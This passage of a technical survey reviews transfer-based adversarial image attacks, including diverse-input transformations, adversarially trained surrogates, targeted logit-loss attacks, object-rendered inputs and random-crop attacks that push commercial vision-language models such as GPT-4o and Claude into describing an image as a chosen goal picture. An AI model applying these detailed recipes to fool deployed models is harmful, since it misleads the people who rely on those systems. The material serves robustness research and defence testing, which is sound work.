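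Wang, Ren and colleagues found that adding the penalty raised success against Inception-v4 from 37.6% to 63.0%, using a DenseNet-201 surrogate and a budget of 16. With a ResNet-34 surrogate, the penalty raised success against the first network trained with ensemble adversarial training from 9.8% to 29.8%. In the same setting, TI reached 22.1% alone and 34.1% with the penalty.

However, the penalty also brings in many altered copies of the image. To estimate it, the attack draws 32 random groups of regions at each step. For each group B, the surrogate classifies one copy without the perturbation in B and one copy with the perturbation only in B. If w is 1, as it was for ResNet surrogates, and the classification loss J is the same score difference as v, the terms for the full perturbation cancel. Apart from a constant, the attack then maximises the average of

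$$v(\Omega\setminus B) + v(B).$$

The attack averages over copies of the image after erasing part of the perturbation from each. Its success could come from this averaging, as with other transformations, so it doesn't establish that weaker interactions are the cause.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that twelve existing methods all weaken interactions. These include momentum, noise averaging, RAP and adversarially trained surrogates, but not DI or TI. The proofs ignore clipping and the sign step, and some of the arguments are informal, such as an analogy with dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network). The interaction explanation is still a conjecture for DI.

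### DI on adversarially trained surrogates

Adversarially trained models have much steadier gradients than ordinary ones, so the noise explanation predicts that averaging will help little when the surrogate is adversarially trained. None of the four explanations, as stated, predicts that averaging will hurt.

Jiang and Chen compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with the Engstrom model, a ResNet-50 that Engstrom and colleagues had adversarially trained with a budget of 4. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with ten steps of MI-FGSM and a budget of 16, with and without DI at p = 1. All four target models were undefended. The success rates in per cent were:

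| Tested on | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 + DI | Engstrom | Engstrom + DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 51.9 | 66.5 | 86.0 | 80.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.9 | 49.2 | 82.3 | 75.5 |
| Swin-B | 40.9 | 54.1 | 68.6 | 55.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 50.7 |
| Average | 44.0 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 65.7 |

DI adds 14.6 points on average with the ordinary surrogate and subtracts 10.3 with the adversarially trained Engstrom model. The Engstrom model is still the better surrogate with DI, but it loses most of its lead.

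With a budget of 4, DI likewise raised the ordinary surrogate's success from 32.5% to 47.1% and lowered the Engstrom model's from 34.9% to 32.0%. Jiang and Chen also tested five adversarially trained surrogates covering four training recipes and four architectures. DI reduced transfer by 4.5 to 18.7 points in all nine pairings where the target came from a different architecture family than the surrogate.

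Similarity between surrogate and target doesn't explain the reversal. When both were ResNet-50s, DI still helped an ordinary surrogate by 1.1 to 1.3 points against adversarially trained targets and hurt an adversarially trained surrogate by 11.6 points against an ordinary target.

### Slightly robust surrogates

Jiang and Chen tested how much adversarial training it takes to reverse the effect, using public ResNet-50s that differ only in their training budget. They used each model to attack 500 images. The middle columns show the success rate on Swin-B in per cent, and the last two show the change due to DI in percentage points.

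| Training budget (0 to 255 scale) | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM + DI | Change on Swin-B | Change on ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 41.2 | 54.2 | +13.0 | +16.0 |
| 0.5 | 88.4 | 82.9 | −5.5 | −0.7 |
| 1 | 86.0 | 79.1 | −6.9 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 78.4 | 65.9 | −12.5 | −5.7 |
| 4 | 62.2 | 51.3 | −10.9 | −7.4 |
| 8 | 44.4 | 37.8 | −6.6 | −9.7 |

On Swin-B, DI already hurts at a training budget of half a grey level. On ViT-B, the changes at 0.5 and 1 are too small to distinguish from zero, and DI starts to clearly hurt at 2. The exact budget at which DI switches from helping to hurting therefore depends on the target.

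The effect is larger in the MI-FGSM column, where adversarially training the surrogate with a budget of 0.5 raises success on Swin-B by 47 points, while adding DI to the ordinary surrogate raises it by 13. An attacker who can choose the surrogate therefore gains far more from slight adversarial training than from DI, but stronger adversarial training removes most of that gain.

Jiang and Chen connect this peak to two earlier papers. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon showed in 2021 that slightly robust surrogates improve targeted transfer. In 2024, Yechao Zhang and colleagues described a trade-off in which stronger adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother, which helps transfer, but makes its gradients less similar to those of other models. Neither effect alone explains why DI changes from helpful to harmful. DI starts to hurt while the surrogate is still close to its best.

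### Resizing does most of the damage

Jiang and Chen separated DI's resizing from its shifting by applying neither, one or both, using the enlarging version of DI. Average success rates in per cent were:

| Surrogates | Neither | Resizing only | Shifting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.3 | 53.0 | 57.1 | 60.2 |
| Adversarially trained | 73.5 | 64.0 | 71.4 | 61.5 |

On ordinary surrogates, resizing adds 4.4 points and shifting adds 8.5. On adversarially trained surrogates, resizing subtracts 9.7 points and shifting subtracts 2.3. Each figure is averaged over the cases with and without the other operation. Shifting is therefore the better of DI's two operations for both kinds of surrogate.

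Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which weakens fine patterns. In a separate test, the shrinking version of DI lowered results on adversarially trained surrogates by 10.4 points with bilinear interpolation, the usual method, and by 5.1 points with bicubic interpolation, which preserves more fine detail. The gain on ordinary surrogates hardly depended on the interpolation method. This suggests that much of the harm comes from smoothing.

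TI, which blurs the gradient itself, reduced success even more than DI. With the Engstrom model as the surrogate, TI lowered success on Swin-B from 67.6% to 49.2%, while DI at p = 0.5 lowered it to 60.7%. Jiang and Chen describe the TI run as a blur alone. If it used the defaults of the Torchattacks library, it also included DI at p = 0.5, but DI at that setting accounts for less than half of the loss.

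### Ten attacks with and without DI

Jiang and Chen also added DI to ten attacks, using the TransferAttack library and Swin-B as the target. This report has not mentioned three of the ten before: the gradient relevance attack (GRA); PGN, which searches for flat maxima; and AdaMSI, which uses an adaptive form of momentum. The success rates are percentages.

| Attack | Engstrom | Engstrom + DI | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 + DI |
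|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 42.2 | 40.5 | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Nesterov momentum | 30.7 | 30.0 | 23.2 | 23.6 |
| Variance tuning | 42.6 | 42.0 | 22.8 | 24.7 |
| Admix | 44.3 | 41.1 | 25.6 | 27.3 |
| SSA | 41.8 | 26.2 | 22.9 | 22.3 |
| SIA | 46.1 | 40.4 | 25.2 | 26.3 |
| GRA | 37.2 | 36.6 | 22.6 | 23.6 |
| PGN | 33.9 | 32.2 | 21.8 | 23.2 |
| BSR | 41.2 | 36.1 | 25.5 | 25.8 |
| AdaMSI | 43.1 | 41.3 | 23.7 | 24.1 |

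DI lowers all ten scores with the Engstrom model as surrogate and raises nine of ten with the ordinary ResNet-50. Because the attacks share the same images and models and much of their method, Jiang and Chen estimate that the ten results carry about as much information as four or five independent ones. On images that both models classify correctly when clean, the pooled effect is −3.9 points for the Engstrom model and +0.8 for the ResNet-50. Both effects are distinguishable from zero, but only four of the ten attacks on each surrogate show a clear effect on their own.

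The table also shows that other transformations don't necessarily hurt an adversarially trained surrogate. Without DI, SIA beats MI-FGSM by 3.9 points on the Engstrom model and Admix beats it by 2.1.

These runs probably didn't reproduce the newer attacks at full strength. In the 2026 benchmark, BSR leads MI-FGSM by 57 points when transferring from a ResNet-50 to a Swin model, but in these runs it leads by only 1.6. The Swin models may differ in size and training, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The panel is better evidence for the direction of DI's effect than for its size.

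### The bias-variance account

Jiang and Chen attribute the reversal to two effects of DI. It moves the gradient away from its original direction, which hurts on every surrogate, but averaging over views also cancels any noise, which helps when the noise is there.

They measure how steady a gradient is by its local gradient consistency (LGC), the average cosine similarity between the gradient at the clean image and at K slightly altered copies:

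$$\mathrm{LGC}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(\nabla_x J(f(x), y),\; \nabla_x J(f(x+\xi_k), y)\big).$$

They use K = 5, and each ξ changes every pixel value by a random amount of at most 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. An LGC of 1 means the gradient's direction doesn't change.

They also averaged the gradients of 20 DI views and calculated a variance ratio and a displacement. The variance ratio is the variance of that average divided by the noise variance of a single ordinary gradient, so a value below 1 means the average is less noisy. The displacement is the distance between the averaged and the original gradient, divided by the original gradient's length.

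| Surrogate | LGC | Variance ratio | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, ordinary | 0.36 | 0.036 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.057 | 0.93 |
| ViT-B/16, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.516 | 0.90 |
| Engstrom ResNet-50, training budget 4 | 0.98 | 1.38 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, training budget 0.5 | 0.99 | 3.17 | 1.03 |
| ViT-B, adversarially trained, budget 8 | 1.00 | 134.5 | 0.59 |

The variance ratio was below 1 for all six ordinary surrogates and above 1 for eight of the nine adversarially trained ones. Mean displacement was similar in the two groups, at 0.98 and 0.85 respectively. When the original gradient has almost no noise, randomly choosing views adds more variation than averaging removes, which explains the ratio of 134.5.

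These ratios overstate how much noise DI removes in a real attack, because they average over 20 views and the attack uses only one per step. Without the averaging, each ratio would be 20 times as large. The ratio for the ordinary ResNet-50 would be about 1.1, so a single DI gradient is no less noisy than an ordinary one. Any noise reduction must come from combining different views over successive steps, for example through momentum, and the measurements don't cover that.

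### The crossover condition

A simplified model shows how the same operation can help one surrogate and hurt another. It treats the gradient as a signal μ plus independent noise of variance σ² in each of n pixel values, and assumes that the direction of μ is also the best direction for attacking the target. The signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{n\sigma^2}.$$

Resizing turns the signal so that its cosine similarity with the original is c. Let q be the share of the noise that survives resizing and averaging, divided by the share of the signal that survives. Both shares refer to squared length. The squared alignment between the attack and the signal is then

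$$\frac{\rho}{\rho+1}\ \text{ without DI}, \qquad \frac{c^2\rho}{\rho+q}\ \text{ with DI}.$$

If q < c² < 1, comparing the two gives the condition for DI to help:

$$\rho < \frac{c^2-q}{1-c^2}.$$

DI helps when the gradient is noisy enough for the noise reduction to outweigh the change of direction. For example, if c = 0.9 and q = 0.05 (invented values), the threshold is ρ = (0.81 − 0.05)/0.19 = 4. At ρ = 1.0, the ratio measured for the ordinary ResNet-50, DI raises the squared alignment from 0.50 to 0.77. At ρ = 37, the ratio measured for the Engstrom model, DI lowers it from 0.97 to 0.81.

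The model proves that a crossover is possible. But its most certain prediction is that any operation that turns a noise-free gradient away from the best direction makes the attack worse, which is almost true by definition.

### Where the account fails

Jiang and Chen tested whether a formula based on measured constants could predict the effect of DI on individual surrogates. They fixed the predictions before running attacks on seven new ImageNet surrogates, five ordinary and two adversarially trained. The formula predicted that DI would hurt on all seven, but it was right only for the two adversarially trained ones. On the five ordinary surrogates, DI added between 9.8 and 23.3 points.

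Part of the problem was that the constants came from averages of 20 views, while the attack used one view per step. But recalculating the formula for a single view left only one of the seven surrogates with any crossover. The model also treats resizing as a fixed linear operation on the gradient, but on real networks the error of that approximation was at least as large as the gradient.

A simpler rule did better. It turns DI off if the surrogate's average LGC exceeds 0.92 and otherwise applies DI with p = 0.8. With the threshold fixed in advance, the rule correctly predicted the direction of DI's effect for all seven surrogates, although one effect was too small to distinguish from zero. This supports using LGC to tell the two groups apart, but it doesn't support the formula, which uses a different measure of consistency.

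The rule was right on only three of seven surrogates on CIFAR-100, a dataset of 32-pixel images with 100 classes. DI changed attack success there by only −0.1 to +1.5 points, so there was little to predict. On CIFAR-10, DI at p = 0.5 lowered attack success by 4.3 and 3.6 points for two adversarially trained surrogates and raised it by 2.1 to 3.9 points for four ordinary ones. The effect is thus weaker on small images, but the CIFAR-100 targets were also all adversarially trained, and Jiang and Chen can't separate the effect of image size from that of the targets' training.

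The ResNet-50 with a training budget of 8 is a more serious exception. Its LGC is only 0.80 and its variance ratio is 0.027, so it resembles an ordinary surrogate that should benefit from DI. Instead, it did 6.6 points worse with DI on Swin-B and 9.7 points worse on ViT-B. Jiang and Chen suspect that the network was too small for such strong adversarial training, which could explain the noisy gradient but not why DI still does harm.

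SSA, which changes an image's frequency content at random, also contradicts the account. DI lowered SSA's success on the Engstrom model by 15.6 points, the largest drop in the panel. Before measuring, Jiang and Chen had recorded a prediction that SSA would make the surrogate's gradient more consistent and so more vulnerable to DI. Instead, a related measure of consistency on the Engstrom model fell from 0.974 to between 0.418 and 0.133, depending on SSA's strength.

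Jiang and Chen don't explain the SSA result, but it seems to be evidence against the wider account too. BSR and SIA lowered the same measure to 0.278 and 0.266, well below the 0.498 of an ordinary ResNet-50 without any transformation. If noisy gradients were enough to make DI useful, DI should have helped all three attacks on the Engstrom model, but it weakened them all. The harm may depend more on how resizing changes the shared signal than on how much noise there is to remove.

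Adding DI's downside to the noise explanation accounts for the difference between the two groups of surrogates better than any of the four explanations alone, but it doesn't reliably predict individual cases. The harm would also fit the ensemble explanation if resized views of an adversarially trained model were poor substitutes for other models, and the interaction explanation if DI strengthened interactions on such surrogates. Neither paper tested these conditions.

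### Testing a defence with a robust surrogate

Adversarially trained surrogates are a natural choice for testing defences because they transfer well. Leaving DI on by default may weaken the attack and make the defence look better than it is. In the main experiment, adversarial examples made on the Engstrom model fooled Swin-B on 68.6% of images without DI and 55.5% with it. Someone who ran only the attack with DI would report an accuracy of 44.5% instead of 31.4%.

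The size of this error for real defences is uncertain, because all the ImageNet targets in the main experiment were undefended. In one CIFAR-10 comparison using an adversarially trained surrogate, DI lowered transfer by 6.8 points against an ordinary VGG-16 but made no difference against an adversarially trained target. The warning may therefore matter more for defences that clean the input before an ordinary classifier than for adversarially trained models.

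A tester has access to the defended model, so they can run the attack with and without DI and report the higher success rate. This doesn't depend on the bias-variance account being right. An attacker who can't query the target has to decide in advance whether to use DI. LGC takes little computation to measure, but it was right for 21 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, the same number as a rule based only on whether the surrogate was adversarially trained. LGC is therefore mainly useful for a downloaded model whose training history is unknown.

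## Targeted attacks and vision-language models

A targeted attack must make the target model give one chosen wrong label, and it transfers far less often than an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) computed targeted perturbations on four surrogates at once and submitted 100 attacked images to the commercial Google Cloud Vision service. With the best of their three loss functions, the true label disappeared from the service's answers for 51% of the images, but the chosen label appeared for only 18%.

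An untargeted perturbation only has to move the image out of the region that a model assigns to the true label. An ImageNet classifier has 999 wrong labels, and the attack succeeds even if the surrogate and the target model predict different ones. A targeted perturbation has to reach the region of one particular label, which may be far away and may lie in a different direction for each model. In one test, targeted attacks succeeded 83.8% of the time when the chosen label was the second most likely for the clean image, and 52.8% of the time when it was the least likely.

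When Zhao, Liu and Larson removed the limit on the perturbation's size, the resulting patterns partly resembled the chosen class. They conclude that targeted transfer depends on features that many models, and people, associate with that class, whereas untargeted attacks can exploit details that mean nothing to people. If so, randomly transforming the image should matter more for targeted attacks, because a pattern that still suggests a goldfish after being resized and moved is less likely to depend on features specific to one network.

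Zhao, Liu and Larson's test of the individual techniques fits this idea. DI alone made targeted attacks transfer reasonably well, while TI alone or momentum alone barely improved on the plain attack, which transferred very poorly. Combining all three worked best. In untargeted attacks from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, however, momentum alone helped about as much as DI. They suggest that DI does better than TI because it creates a new view at every step, while momentum steadies the attack's direction without making it more specific to the target class.

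### The logit loss and more steps

Targeted attacks usually lower the cross-entropy loss −log p_t, where p_t is the surrogate's probability for the chosen label t. As p_t approaches 1, the error signal at that label's raw score z_t, called a logit, fades to almost nothing. Zhao, Liu and Larson replaced this loss with

$$L_{logit} = -z_t,$$

whose derivative is always −1, so the attack can keep improving after the surrogate is already certain.

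The shrinking signal can't be the full explanation. The sign step discards the gradient's size, and the momentum rule printed in the paper divides each gradient by its size anyway. Only an implementation that skipped this division would suffer directly, because old, larger gradients would then dominate the accumulated sum. The two losses also differ in direction, however:

$$\nabla_x(-\log p_t) = -(1-p_t)\,\nabla_x\Big(z_t - \log\sum_{j\neq t} e^{z_j}\Big).$$

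Cross-entropy widens the gap between the scores of the target label and the other labels, while the logit loss only raises the target label's score. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports that this gap grows quickly in the first few steps with cross-entropy, but keeps growing throughout the attack with the logit loss. The logit loss also raises the scores of other wrong labels. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) describes a way to rescale the logits that works better than the plain logit loss.

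The benefit of the logit loss appears only with many steps. These are targeted success rates in per cent, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 16, and DI, TI and momentum in every attack:

| Target model | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | Cross-entropy, 300 steps | Logit, 20 steps | Logit, 100 steps | Logit, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 26.9 | 42.6 | 29.3 | 63.3 | 72.5 |
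| VGG-16 | 17.3 | 30.4 | 24.0 | 55.7 | 62.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 9.4 |

Earlier papers had usually stopped at 20 steps or fewer, which hid most of what DI could do for targeted attacks.

The choice of loss matters much less when the attacker's surrogates resemble the target model. With several related surrogates and 100 steps, cross-entropy averaged 87.7% and the logit loss 88.1%.

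### Printing the image on objects

Even with the logit loss and 300 steps, an attack from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 rarely succeeded. Byun, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input*, made the views more varied. They reasoned that people still recognise a picture printed on a mug or a pillow, so a good targeted example should survive the same treatment. One step of object-based diverse inputs (ODI) runs as follows:

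1. Pick a package, a pillow or a book at random from a set of 3D models.
2. Paint the object in a random colour and place the current adversarial image on its surface.
3. Draw a random camera angle, distance and lighting, and render the object in front of a random background.
4. Compute the logit loss on the rendered picture, carry the gradient back through the renderer to the flat image, and take the usual step.

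Athalye and colleagues had also differentiated through a renderer, but to make an adversarial object. In ODI, the object is only a tool for crafting the flat image that the attacker submits.

The table compares ODI with resized diverse inputs, which enlarge and pad the image, then shrink it back. All the attacks use TI, momentum, the logit loss and 300 steps. Success rates are percentages, and the average covers four surrogates with nine target models each.

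| Transformation | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | Average | Seconds per image from ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 71.4 | 10.5 | 12.6 | 2.7 |
| Resized diverse inputs | 82.9 | 32.4 | 20.3 | 2.3 |
| Resized diverse inputs and SI | 88.5 | 56.6 | 27.5 | 11.2 |
| ODI | 86.8 | 67.4 | 37.6 | 6.0 |
| ODI and variance tuning | 89.2 | 74.5 | 47.0 | 57.2 |

ODI triples DI's average success rate and beats the combination with SI while taking about half as long. Its advantage is largest where the models differ most. Against DenseNet-121, which is easily fooled by examples made on ResNet-50, SI with resized inputs still does slightly better. Byun and colleagues summarise their result as a rise from 28.3% to 47.0%, but the higher figure includes variance tuning, which makes the attack take almost ten times as long.

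All of these attacks had low success rates against adversarially trained networks. On the two tested, ODI's success rate was at most 1.7% alone and 8.7% with variance tuning. Transformations that make an image resemble the target class to ordinary networks don't seem to be enough against adversarially trained ones.

Results depend heavily on the choice of object. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, a ball alone averaged 19.0%, a T-shirt 21.4%, a cup 28.0%, a package 36.4%, a pillow 38.5% and a book 38.8%. The package, pillow and book together reached 42.6%, while all six objects reached 39.7%. The main results therefore use those three objects. Because they were chosen for their performance against the same nine target models, the main results may slightly overstate ODI's performance.

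A book cover is flat, so rendering a picture on it mostly changes the picture's perspective, size, position and lighting. The book cover's good result suggests that curved surfaces contribute little. Projective transformations like those of the perspective-invariant attack might achieve much of ODI's gain without a renderer, but Byun and colleagues didn't test this.

### Mixing in clean features

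Clean feature mixup (CFM) adds interference inside the surrogate that the perturbation has to overcome, instead of transforming the input. Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, argue that without this interference, a targeted attack tends to find a few features early on that sway the surrogate and then keeps pushing them, though another network may not rely on those features.

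Before the attack, CFM passes a batch of clean images through the surrogate and stores the outputs of its deeper layers. At each later step, every one of these layers mixes stored outputs into its current ones with some probability. For image i,

$$h_i' = (1-\alpha_i)\odot h_i + \alpha_i \odot h^{clean}_{s_i},$$

where h stands for the layer's output, s_i for a randomly chosen image in the batch, and α_i for random mixing ratios, one for each channel of the output.

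The stored features pull the prediction back toward the true label if s_i is the attacked image itself, and usually toward the label of s_i if it is another image. Suppose the attack has raised a feature from 0.4 to 2.0. Mixing in a quarter of the image's own clean feature lowers it to 0.75 × 2.0 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 1.6, so the attack benefits from using other features too.

Admix also mixes in other images, but at the input, and it needs 15 gradients per step. CFM needs one extra pass through the surrogate for the whole attack and a little arithmetic at each step. Byun, Kwon and colleagues don't apply CFM to the early layers, because their large outputs change too much when the input moves. They report that CFM clearly outperformed earlier methods in tests on 20 models.

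*Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) describes an attack that gives the surrogate both the whole image and a local part of it, and rewards similar features for the two. Adding this similarity reward to attacks with SI, Admix or ODI raised their average targeted success. The gain was small with the logit loss, which can grow without limit and so tends to outweigh the similarity reward.

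### Cropping to match another image

Vision-language models accept images and text and answer in text. They have no fixed list of labels, so attackers often use a second picture, the goal image, as the target. They try to make the model describe the attacked image as if it were the goal image. The surrogates are image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Many attacks use versions of CLIP, which is trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings.

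Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced M-Attack, which uses a random crop as its transformation. At each of 300 steps it cuts a rectangle covering 50% to 100% of the attacked image's area, enlarges it to full size, and does the same with the goal image. With f_j for the m surrogate encoders and T and T′ for the two random crops, a sign step then raises the average cosine similarity of the embeddings:

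$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{T,T'}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(f_j(T(x+\delta)),\, f_j(T'(x_{goal}))\big).$$

Only pixels inside the crop receive a gradient. A square crop covering at least half the image has sides at least 71% as long as the image's, so it always includes the middle 41% along each axis. The centre therefore changes at every step, while the edges change only at some. This is consistent with the paper's heat maps, which show the perturbation concentrated in the middle.

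Li and colleagues tested the effect of cropping by removing it from one or both images. Without any cropping, the attacked image's embedding came closest to the goal image's on the surrogates, but the attack transferred worst, so it had overfit to them. Cropping only the attacked image worked nearly as well as cropping both, while cropping only the goal image mostly failed.

Replacing the crop with rotation or shifting also gave decent results, but random colour changes did much worse. Li and colleagues conclude that each step has to work on a local part of the picture. However, cropping, rotating and shifting also move the remaining pixels, whereas colour changes don't. Testing DI, which enlarges and pads the whole image, would have shown whether movement alone is enough.

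The size of the crop matters too. These are success rates in per cent on 100 images with a budget of 16, against three commercial models that were current in early 2025:

| Share of the area that each crop keeps | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 40% | 57 | 63 | 0 |
| 10% to 90% | 90 | 81 | 12 |
| 50% to 90% | 95 | 85 | 22 |
| 50% to 100% | 95 | 78 | 26 |

Small crops probably lose too much of the object, as overly strong transformations do in attacks on classifiers.

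The scores depend heavily on what counts as success. The attacked model captions both pictures, and a language model rates the captions' similarity from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues count any rating above 0.3 as a success, although their instructions describe ratings from 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar". In a larger test with 1,000 images, the success rate on GPT-4o was 86.8% at a threshold of 0.3, 61.4% at 0.5 and 5.6% at 0.9.

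### Unstable gradients from one crop to the next

Cropping also makes the gradient unstable. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) drew two crops of the same attacked image, kept the goal crop fixed, and compared the gradients on the pixels both crops contained. The cosine similarity fell below 0.1 once the shared area was less than 80% of the area the two crops covered together. It was almost zero between successive steps of M-Attack, where the goal crop also changes.

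They trace this to the encoders' architecture. A vision transformer divides an image into patches on a fixed grid, so a small shift changes which pixels share a patch. Its gradient also has sharp spikes, which no longer line up after a shift of a few pixels. A ResNet-50's gradient pattern stayed consistent when the crops overlapped heavily.

These encoders are far from shift-invariant, so an attacker has much to gain from averaging over real crops. The successor, M-Attack-V2, averages ten crops of the attacked image at each step. Write each crop's gradient as a shared part μ plus a part ξ that varies from crop to crop with variance σ². If the attack draws K crops independently,

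$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k\Big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{K}.$$

The similarity between successive steps rose to about 0.2. Under this simple model, 0.2 with ten crops corresponds to about 0.02 with one, which agrees with the measurement for M-Attack.

Cropping the attacked image gives a new view of the same perturbation, but cropping the goal image changes what the perturbation should imitate. M-Attack-V2 therefore crops the goal image only slightly, less than the earlier attack did, and adds two similar photos as extra goals.

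Removing these changes lowered success, in per cent, on two OpenAI models:

| Version | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Full M-Attack-V2 | 58 | 68 |
| One crop per step instead of ten | 44 | 57 |
| One crop per step and no extra goal images | 32 | 49 |

The direction of averaging's effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, the full attack scores 76% on GPT-6 Luna and 60% on GPT-6 Astra. The two scores for the same attack on Luna differ by 18 points, more than the 14 points attributed to averaging. In a separate test, increasing the number of crops from five to 40 raised success on GPT-6 Astra from 62% to 70%.

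Averaging also requires more computation. Zhao, Li and colleagues point out that M-Attack-V2 does better with 100 steps than M-Attack does with 500, but at ten crops per step, M-Attack-V2 processes 1,000 crops while M-Attack processes 500.

Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, ran M-Attack-V2 and two other recent attacks for 300 steps with the same three encoders. They tested the images on six open vision-language models with the stricter threshold of 0.5. M-Attack-V2 averaged 50.5% and needed 1,366 trillion arithmetic operations per image. PRAFAttack, which also matches features from the encoders' intermediate layers, averaged 61.6% with 57 trillion. In this test, matching features from more layers was therefore a much better use of computation than averaging over more crops.
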